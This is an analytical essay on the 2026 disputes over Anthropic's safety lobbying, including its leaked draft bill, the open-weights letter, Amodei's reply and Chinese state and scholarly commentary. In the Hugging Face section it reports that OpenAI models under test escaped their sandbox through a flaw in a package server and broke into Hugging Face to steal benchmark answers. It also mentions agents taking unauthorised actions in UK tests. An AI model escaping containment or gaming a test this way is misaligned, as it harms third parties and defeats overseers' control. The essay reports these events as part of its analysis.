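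If anything, the episode gave Anthropic another reason to lobby, because a law could protect it from sudden orders. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also uses the case to show how uncertain developers and officials are when no clear law exists. Yao Xu and Guo Borui conclude that companies that rely too heavily on state power may become its victims. That warning is reasonable, but this order resulted from a reported flaw in Fable's safeguards, not from Anthropic's support for American strategy.

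### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately offering members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But blocking a model would be considerably harder under the draft than under the framework.

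| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm in any of four categories | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
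| Who can block it | Several options, including an agency acting alone or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | Government should set standards and explore licensing and shared funding | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and labs may pay them |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures | Overrides state frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

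Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes the conditions for blocking a model under Anthropic's bill. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a judge, who would not have to defer to its opinion or the evaluators'. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

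Chen Yuli (陈玉立) analysed the draft for Huxiu (虎嗅网) two days after Politico's report. The full text was not yet public, so she took the thresholds for coverage from the June framework. By her count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet them, but she gives no figures for the five companies. The draft's thresholds may differ from the framework's, though the spokesperson's statement makes it reasonable to assume they are the same.

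Chen Yuli objects that no publicly known AI accident has been serious enough to meet the draft's conditions for halting a model. This is true but doesn't show that the power is useless, because the conditions concern risk, and a rule against catastrophes should work before the first one happens. The word "imminent" in the conditions is a bigger problem, because officials might be unable to show that anyone was about to use a new open-weight model in an attack. Once someone was, it would be too late to recall the copies.

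Chen Yuli was more perceptive about a clause that stops other federal departments from halting frontier models on their own. She connects it to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February. After the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the government told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Chen says Anthropic won its court case in August but could not recover the contracts and customers it had already lost. The June order fits her explanation just as well, since the draft would presumably have made the Commerce Department go to a judge first.

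The timing of the leak also made her think of Anthropic's stock-market listing. The company had held an investor day on October 14 and planned to start presenting its shares to investors in November. But she writes that nobody knows who gave Politico the draft, and that the evidence is far from showing that the leak was planned. Huxiu's summary above the article leaves out this caution and says that the draft supports the listing. A company staging a leak would probably have chosen a bill that its allies liked, but within days *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive.

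### Whether the draft is a moat

Chen Yuli accepts that most start-ups would fall outside the rules, which makes her version of the moat argument better than the Fudan one. She argues that the barrier would come later, when a start-up grew large enough to be covered and suddenly needed risk tests, outside evaluators, regular reports, a system for handling incidents, and people to deal with the government. Money, chips and data centres would no longer be enough to compete.

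The height of that barrier would depend on the cost of compliance. If compliance cost $30 million a year (an invented figure), a start-up that had just reached $500 million in AI revenue would pay 6 percent of that revenue, while Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $60 billion by the summer, would pay 0.05 percent. For a start-up that met the spending threshold instead, compliance would add at most 3 percent to a research budget of $1 billion. These costs would put start-ups at a real disadvantage, but they would rarely decide whether a company could compete at the frontier.

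Congress could phase in the duties as developers grow, which would reduce their incentive to stay just below a threshold. If protecting newcomers matters, that would be better than dropping the tests.

Chen Yuli is more careful when she compares Anthropic with the other large labs. She doubts that Anthropic would have the lowest compliance costs of the five, since Google is richer, but thinks that Anthropic's existing procedures fit the proposed rules best. This is probably true, and Yao Xu and Guo Borui made much the same point in June. But Chen also says that Google, OpenAI and Meta already have safety and policy teams, so Anthropic's advantage over those three might last only until they adjust their procedures.

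She also believes that a legal definition of safety would help Anthropic sell to large companies, because buyers could write the legal requirements into their contracts. As evidence that a safety reputation is valuable, she cites Anthropic's 41 percent of the market for business AI subscriptions in June, just ahead of OpenAI's 39.5 percent, and its 54 percent share of business use of AI for coding. These figures don't show why companies buy Claude, and those choosing a coding model may simply want the one that writes the best code.

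American safety advocates attacked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, the draft would do little for safety. It would also do little to protect the five companies from new competitors, because that protection depends on compliance being expensive, and a newcomer could buy a cheap audit as easily as Anthropic could.

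The advocates' account of Anthropic's motive is closer to what Chen Yuli says about the Pentagon. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it probably made frontier models harder to restrict in court than they already were. Safety advocates had quarrelled with Anthropic before, but they had often worked for the same laws. They had more to lose than Altman or Sacks by attacking the company, so their criticism deserves more weight.

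If the draft is an attempt at capture, it looks more like the kind that Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about, in which companies obtain rules too weak to restrain them. The advocates could compare it with a stronger bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators and require them to be licensed, though Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security and automated research. The events of February and June gave Anthropic good reasons to want protection from arbitrary orders, but a law could provide that protection without making judges consider the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of allowing it.

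Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic would change the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

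## July 2026: The open-weights letter and China's interest in the same cause

Anthropic's June framework would have put powerful open-weight models through the same tests as closed ones. By then, Chinese companies made most of the best open-weight models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and much of the American technology industry signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict such models. Chinese commentators quoted the letter's supporters against Anthropic, but China has its own reasons to want its models to spread.

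### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Chinese labs are short of chips. As Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. A lab that sells access to a popular model needs enough chips to serve every customer. If it publishes the weights instead, other people run the model on their own hardware, and developers around the world improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their chips to a model when they have its weights.

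Some labs also found that foreigners wouldn't buy from them unless their models were open. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said the company wanted to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". Li also said it had to be open to enter the American market, because people there don't accept a Chinese company's paid service. Companies with plenty of customers at home are less keen to open their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba hasn't released the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

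The Chinese government has its own interest in open weights, since a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model at any time, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. A ministry, a bank or the army can run a model offline on classified data if it has the weights.

Official texts present openness more generously. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a potential international public good and called for cross-border open-source communities. On July 17, 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against reading this as an unconditional endorsement. The second of the four views on AI that Xi listed was about security and keeping the technology controllable.

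Chinese open-weights models have spread quickly. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the Hugging Face platform, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and a colleague wrote that countries that accept such models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own.

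Commentators who make the hegemony argument accuse the United States of something close to this. Zhang's plan is one academic's view, and a downloaded model gives its maker less power than a subscription does, because nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. But anyone who objects when Americans turn a technical lead into influence over the rules should object to Zhang's plan too.

### The letter of July 24

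Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and the model performed close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the open-weights letter as the industry's response to the Kimi release.

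Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own, give customers control over their data, and prevent a few providers from keeping the gains. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

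The signatories also admitted that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model once its weights are released and modified versions are hard to trace. They still considered a prohibition the wrong response, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need equally capable models. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

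The letter was a reaction to a Chinese model, but it does not mention China. Its stated aim is American leadership, which appears in the title and the last sentence. Huang emphasized international development when he shared the letter in his first post on X. The State of AI quotes him as writing that AI will "be built by every country", which would also benefit his company because it sells chips internationally.

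The signatories and the Chinese labs both oppose a ban, but they disagree about what should happen next. The letter's proposals would help American developers produce open models that compete with Qwen and Kimi. Other American supporters of openness are blunter about competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models at home would let other countries lead in them, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s greed is handing the AI race to China* (2026) attacks Anthropic's closed models because they might help America lose that race. A Chinese writer can borrow these criticisms of Anthropic only by leaving out their purpose, as was true of Casado's criticisms in 2023.

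Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text but a longer list of signatories, with more than 270 by August 3. None of the leading Chinese labs signed, though the computer maker Lenovo did. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, also signed.

Signing the letter required little, as OpenAI's case shows. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two labs as sharing a position against open-model advocates. OpenAI signed within days, as did Google. Neither had to publish the weights of its best models, and both still depended on selling access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the signings left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies share.

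### Amodei's reply

On July 27, the day Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", much as Chinese officials do. He also rejected a ban on US businesses using Chinese models, agreeing with his critics that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He wrote that it would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

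Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression. He thought whether the weights were open was irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trained in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore repeated his requests for chip controls and for action against large-scale distillation. His third proposal, mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, addressed a different danger, the misuse of models for cyber or biological attacks.

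The denial is accurate as far as Anthropic's public proposals go, but the tests could still stop some open models. Filters and monitoring can help a closed model pass a test. Published weights come without them, so an equally capable open model might fail the same test. That could be the right result if the open model is more dangerous, though to its developer it would look like a ban. Amodei wanted the tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and mentioned research into training methods that might make them safer.

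He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thought it might, at least for biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too. The table shows why China's agreement matters.

| Rule | American open-weight lab | Chinese open-weight lab | American start-up that uses Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on businesses using Chinese models | Loses a competitor | Loses American users | Has to switch models |
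| Mandatory tests, with China taking part | Must pass before release | Must pass before release | Loses only models that fail |
| Mandatory tests, without China | Must pass before release | Releases as before | Can keep using Kimi |

In the last case, the tests would burden American open-weight developers but not their Chinese competitors. Washington would then be under pressure to add the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want. He did not say what the United States should do if China refused.

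Amodei disagreed with the letter's argument about defenders. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn common materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The letter's argument is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. The letter includes no example from biology.

Readers could find all of this in Chinese. 李 (2026), *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* ("Anthropic denies supporting a ban on open-weight AI and calls for stronger safety tests"), is a neutral account of the reply on the trade site IT168. It covers Amodei's three requests and the signatories' case. Its opening closely follows eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026), published in English the day before.

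凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026) ("Taking partners' business and promoting a closed AI ecosystem: Silicon Valley turns against Anthropic"), the Phoenix technology desk's digest of a Wall Street Journal report, also quoted both sides. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, made the standard capture argument that Anthropic spreads panic about AI models and that public fear gives it leverage to get favourable rules. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended the company. He said the worry about publishing the most capable models was real and widely shared, because people immediately break the safeguards on any open model and "once the model is out, there is nothing you can do".

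The digest also shows that much of the anger at Anthropic had little to do with safety. In April the company launched a design tool that some people saw as an attack on Figma, one of its partners, and start-up founders began to fear that Anthropic would take their customers too. This weakens Amodei's earlier claim that Anthropic had no reason to harm its start-up customers, though selling a competing product is different from lobbying for a law.

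### She Zongming's essay

The liveliest Chinese attack on Anthropic, by the columnist She Zongming, appeared on Phoenix's website the same morning as the digest. Its title, *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* ("Advice to Anthropic: the sea of closure is boundless, open source is the shore"), puns on a Buddhist saying about repentance. The essay is full of film and pop-song jokes, and its first part mostly lists Anthropic's critics.

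Several of them had made the capture argument since 2023. Andrew Ng told Anthropic that it didn't have to open its own models but should not stop others from doing so. His remark assumes that Anthropic was trying to stop others, which Amodei denied. Yann LeCun applauded the letter. Bill Gurley said Anthropic was protecting its commercial interests, and David Sacks urged the industry to watch the company closely. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, said it was more interesting to see who hadn't signed, and attached a picture of Claude. The essay doesn't mention that Lee's company competes with Anthropic.

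She Zongming is more careful than most Chinese writers about the critics' interests. An Anthropic researcher, Julian Schrittwieser, had sarcastically asked when Nvidia would publish the source code of CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips, and when Microsoft would publish that of Windows. She Zongming admits that the companies open only what helps them. When open models do well, Nvidia sells more chips, Microsoft rents out more cloud computing, and Meta attracts developers who strengthen its hold on advertising and social media.

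The columnist then argues that this doesn't excuse Anthropic, because supporting open source has never meant giving everything away, and companies that share a little are entitled to criticise one that shares nothing. That is a fair answer to Schrittwieser's joke, but the claim that Anthropic has contributed almost nothing is overstated. In 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, which its rivals now also use.

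She Zongming admits that Nvidia and Microsoft act out of self-interest, but still treats self-interest as the best explanation of what Anthropic says about safety. The essay argues that Anthropic's valuation of around a trillion dollars depends on the scarcity of closed frontier models, so free alternatives would destroy its pricing power. That financial interest is as good a reason to discount Amodei's opinion as chip sales are to discount Huang's, but it has no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a virus. The essay mostly responds to that question with mockery, comparing Amodei to an immortal from a Chinese legend who wants to save all living things.

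She Zongming's essay likens Anthropic to a company that sells safes, runs into the street shouting that thieves are everywhere, and lobbies officials to weld shut every door without one of its products. The comparison fits if Anthropic wants a ban, but the evidence for that is mainly the New York Times report of private lobbying for limits on Chinese models, so the argument depends on what Anthropic asked for in private. The essay also equates Amodei's three public proposals with a Huawei ban for AI. This is reasonable for the chip controls, which are aimed at China, but not for the safety tests, which would apply to Anthropic too.

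Amodei wrote about keeping powerful chips out of "authoritarian hands", but She Zongming writes "×× forces" (××势力) and jokes that it is terribly hard to guess whom Amodei means. Readers therefore learn that Amodei is hostile to China, but not that he is worried about surveillance and repression. The IT168 report, published three minutes earlier, used the word "authoritarian" and mentioned both worries, though it did not name the Communist Party. The word was evidently printable, so She Zongming may have left it out simply to make the joke.

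She Zongming also says that anyone who has lived through "非必要不××" ("no ×× unless necessary") should scoff at Amodei's logic, because safety is no reason to shut everything off. The phrase echoes the slogans of China's pandemic lockdowns. The columnist is using people's experience of the Chinese government's excessive caution to criticise an American company, and readers could easily apply the lesson to Chinese rules.

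### What happened at Hugging Face

She Zongming attributes Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for openness to the quality of the Chinese models and to an incident at Hugging Face, which the essay calls a slap in the face for Anthropic's claim that closed models are safer. The essay correctly says that an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. It also says that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused to help analyse the attack and that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 finally contained it.

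OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. As OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21, the models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to steal them.

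Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, but the safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name these models, so the disclosure doesn't confirm the essay's claim about Fable 5. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

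However, GLM 5.2 only analysed the logs and didn't contain the attack. Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion by closing the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. American reporting also exaggerated the model's role. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company had used the model to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits an alert system that was already running and doesn't say which model that system uses.

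People drew different lessons from the same facts. Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He runs a business built on open models and helped organise a protest in San Francisco in support of them. In its own, more moderate disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

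The lockout was a failure, and it supports the letter's point about defenders. But the attack also shows what a capable model can do without safeguards. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Anyone who downloads a model can do much the same to it. If OpenAI had published these models' weights, other people could have repeated the attack on targets with weaker defences.

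OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. This is a partial solution for companies that want both guardrails and good defenders, because OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender, and a small firm may not have approval when it is attacked.

### Yao Xu on Washington's tests

In August, Yao Xu, the Fudan scholar who co-wrote both June papers on Anthropic, wrote about the US government's treatment of open models in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (Yao, 2026), an article for the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. The article examines a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government test a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. After a White House meeting on August 4, it emerged that the scheme would cover only the most capable closed models that pose a national security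 risk.

Yao's first explanation is practical. OpenAI controls its models' weights and release dates, so officials can test early, but they can't make the same arrangement with everyone who has downloaded an open model. That difference applies only after release. Before then, an open-weight lab controls its weights as fully as OpenAI does, and a test would be more valuable because nobody can recall the weights later.

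Yao's other two explanations are therefore more useful. One is that the White House is balancing Anthropic, which wants to use safety to protect closed models from competition, against Nvidia, which supports open models in order to "sell more shovels", like a merchant in a gold rush. The other is that the White House is responding to hawks who worry that limits on open releases would weaken American developers without stopping Chinese ones. Yao is unusual among Chinese commentators in being equally suspicious of both companies.

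Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) supports Yao's main claim, reporting that the framework states explicitly that it does not restrict open models after their release. Axios also reports that the administration was still separately considering whether to restrict Chinese models through rules on access and government purchasing, so the exemption did not guarantee that Kimi and Qwen would remain unrestricted.

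The White House's choice is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic had captured the policy. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models, but the White House chose voluntary tests of closed models only, which puts the burden on companies like his. Yao makes one good counterargument, that passing an early test could help a closed lab win government contracts.

The article takes the dangers more seriously than the June papers did. Yao writes that hypothetical risks have become "visible events" this year, and cites the attack on Hugging Face and 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet during British government tests. Seventeen of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

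### How much danger open weights add

There is less evidence on misuse than either side suggests. Bryan may be right that people break the safeguards on open models immediately, but that matters only if the models can do something dangerous. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that rated the leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. If so, the weights already published may add little to what attackers could do without them.

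A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger models. The point about computing power is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, and a criminal who needs only a few copies could rent or steal the hardware.

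Documented cases don't settle whether open-weight models are safe, because misuse of them is hard to detect. Anthropic has records when someone abuses Claude and can publish a report, but Moonshot has none when someone abuses a downloaded copy of Kimi on a private server. Even Hugging Face, which had every command in its logs, could not tell at first whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open one. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it would also be wrong to assume that there are many hidden ones.

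### Limits in Beijing

Chinese scholars and officials have begun to worry about the same thing. In May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, put frontier technology through security reviews and export controls, and in principle not publish technology that affects national security. Huang Li, a scholar with a state research grant, wants the government to bar developers from publishing any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the tiered approach to the public.

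Huang's rule is stricter than anything Amodei asked for in his reply. Amodei proposed tests and left open what they would find about open weights, whereas Huang would forbid publishing any model that had the dangerous ability. The presence of this concern in Chinese legal scholarship suggests that it is not only a way to protect Anthropic's revenue.

Officials were also considering limits. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had discussed export restrictions with the authorities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) adds that the talks covered both open and closed models. FDD is a hawkish American think tank, but Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* gives a similar account and stresses that officials had not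 yet decided anything.

On October 16, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also ban exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes an exception for foreigners who use a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the developer's own servers.

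| | White House framework, August 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The most capable closed models that pose a national security risk, before release | 23 AI technologies, including overseas deployment of models that contain restricted ones |
| What it leaves out | Open-weight models after release | Foreign access through an API |
| Force | Voluntary | Binding if the ministries adopt it |

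If publishing weights counts as deploying a model overseas, the Chinese draft would be stricter on open models than on closed ones, the reverse of the American framework. A lab could keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model but could not let them download it. That would favour companies with a closed model to sell. Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting the same outcome in Washington.

The stated reasons, national security and preventing the outflow of core technology, closely resemble Anthropic's reasons for its own restrictions. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) relays the official position that the revision is routine and not directed at any country. Security may well be the main concern, since a government with a strong interest in spreading its models would need a serious reason to limit them. Rivalry with Washington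 could be another reason, because Beijing gains leverage if foreign companies depend on Chinese models that it can withhold.

The draft had not stopped open releases by late October. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 for download within a week of the draft's publication. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply but was not doing so.

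## August to December 2026: From corporate interest to who defines AI safety

Officials in Beijing were considering limits on Chinese models while preparing to discuss AI with Washington. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, and Xi was due in the United States on September 24. On August 30, Yuyuan Tantian published "Anthropic has caught the American disease", an essay that starts with Anthropic's behaviour and ends with the question of which country decides what counts as dangerous AI.

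### An account close to the state

The state broadcaster, CCTV, started Yuyuan Tantian in 2019, during the trade war with the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) confirms the account's link to CCTV. The account attacked the H20 chips after Beijing had raised questions about possible back doors in them. The essay on Anthropic also followed official action, appearing more than a month after China's industry ministry named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a security risk that could send users' location and identity to remote servers.

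Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as "frequently used to signal official policy thinking", so the essay is good evidence of what officials were willing to see published before the talks. But a government can disavow a social media post much more easily than a spokesperson's statement. Bloomberg's headline attributes the terms to China itself, which makes the essay sound more binding than it was.

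### From a coding tool to a world order

Yuyuan Tantian (2026) begins with Amodei's hope that AI will cure most diseases and double the human lifespan. It then asks how a company that believed it was saving humanity became, in the English translation, "synonymous, in people’s eyes, with overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

Their answer starts with Claude Code. In January a developer noticed that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds, and got no substantive reply from Anthropic about why. Since August 14, the tool has by default decided which actions need the user's permission. The writers see this as the behavior of a company that thinks its mission entitles it to know more than its users and to decide for them. Some of this is a fair complaint about privacy. Their example of an option that skips permission checks is weaker, because the user has to switch it on and its name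 starts with "dangerously". None of these examples bears on whether Anthropic is right about biological weapons or loss of control.

The writers then accuse the American government of failing to stop the company. Officials had planned an executive order that would give them 90 days of access to frontier models before release, but the final version gave them 30 days and made participation voluntary. The writers think Washington gave way to keep its technological hegemony.

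Yuyuan Tantian then discusses a long essay that Amodei wrote in 2024, before the policy essay that the Fudan scholars criticised. The 2024 essay contains an earlier version of his plan for a coalition of democracies, which would use AI to gain military superiority and attract other countries by sharing the benefits. Yuyuan Tantian describes the plan accurately and notes that it would require very close cooperation between AI companies and governments, but leaves out Amodei's reason for the plan, his fear that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression. It compares him with Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, who wants Silicon Valley to take part in national defence again.

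The writers argue that Anthropic turned to making rules after it fell out with the Pentagon, and that its lobbying, its $40 million donation and its share sale all served to buy the power to define which models are dangerous. They have the order of events wrong. Anthropic asked for chip controls in January 2025 and endorsed California's SB 53 that September, months before the Pentagon quarrel of February 2026.

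The writers finally apply their argument to the coming talks. They say the United States wants the safety boundary it drew to become the global default. They conclude that by proposing controls on frontier models, it is asking China to accept an order that American companies helped to define.

Unlike most people who make the capture argument, Yuyuan Tantian believes Anthropic is sincere. It says the company thinks its own safety standard is the world's, and that this lack of self-doubt is the greatest danger. Yann LeCun said something similar in 2023 when he attributed the lab leaders' behaviour to a superiority complex. If he and Yuyuan Tantian are right, Anthropic isn't inventing dangers to make money. But a sincere company can still define safety in a way that suits it, and outsiders would still need a way to check whether it has.

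### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Anthropic gains commercially from rules that treat powerful models as dangerous. (Western critics made this claim first.)
2. By lobbying, donating and working with the government, Anthropic influences which models American officials treat as dangerous. (Western critics made this claim too.)
3. American officials adopt the company's definition because it also serves American power. (Added.)
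4. The United States tries to make that definition the default for other countries. (Added.)
5. A definition that American companies helped to write serves American dominance, so China should not accept it. (Added.)

The claims about Anthropic's profits and its influence on officials alone make up the capture argument, and the three added claims turn it into the hegemony argument. Yuyuan Tantian quotes no Western critic by name and refers only to growing doubts among American intellectuals about the tech giants' monopoly. Thirteen days earlier, David Sacks had listed Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration and its allied organisations as evidence of capture, but nothing in the essay shows that the idea came from him.

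Anthropic's commercial interest is real, as earlier Chinese critics had argued, though its own proposals would exempt most small developers. The claim about influence is harder to support. The executive order is poor evidence for it because the order's review is short and voluntary, whereas Amodei had asked for mandatory tests. Anthropic's higher lobbying spending shows that it was trying to influence policy but doesn't establish that it succeeded.

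### Whether the company and the state agree

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that American officials adopted Anthropic's definition. Six months earlier, Chinese scholars had described the two sides as opponents. In *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, Yao and Li (2026) recount how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 17:01 on February 27 to remove all restrictions on military use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to requisition and modify the model. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

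Yao and Li ask in their paper's subtitle who defines the guardrails of AI safety, and Yuyuan Tantian asks the same question. In February, however, Anthropic and the US government were fighting over the answer. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a reaction that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power". Yuyuan Tantian describes the dispute only as a quarrel over who controlled the model. It leaves out that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the autonomous selection of targets, and that the government then cut the company off.

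Readers also don't learn that the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June. In July, Axios called Anthropic the most isolated leader in AI and reported that its relations with policymakers were strained. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic writes Washington's definition of danger.

Companies and governments can share an aim, though, and still quarrel over the terms on which they pursue it. Yao and Li also describe Claude as the first commercial large language model on classified American military networks, and cite a Wall Street Journal report that Palantir's systems had integrated it deeply into intelligence processing. Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted the United States to have the best military AI. That supports the general charge that the company serves American power, but Yuyuan Tantian's argument also requires the two to agree on which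 models are dangerous, and in February and June they did not.

The American critics are also an awkward source for the hegemony argument because some of them reach the opposite conclusion about American power. *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Anthropic of begging for government intervention out of selfishness "at the expense of America’s technological supremacy". It makes the capture argument but concludes that Anthropic's safety campaign weakens American dominance. Sacks holds a similar view. A Chinese writer can agree with them about Anthropic's motive and disagree about the effect, but then needs separate evidence that the effect is American dominance.

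### Whether Washington exports the definition

The best evidence for that comes from Anthropic itself, in Amodei's coalition of democracies and in a policy paper the company released on May 14, "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) summarises the paper's first scenario as one in which the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead of China and dominates the writing of AI rules and governance standards.

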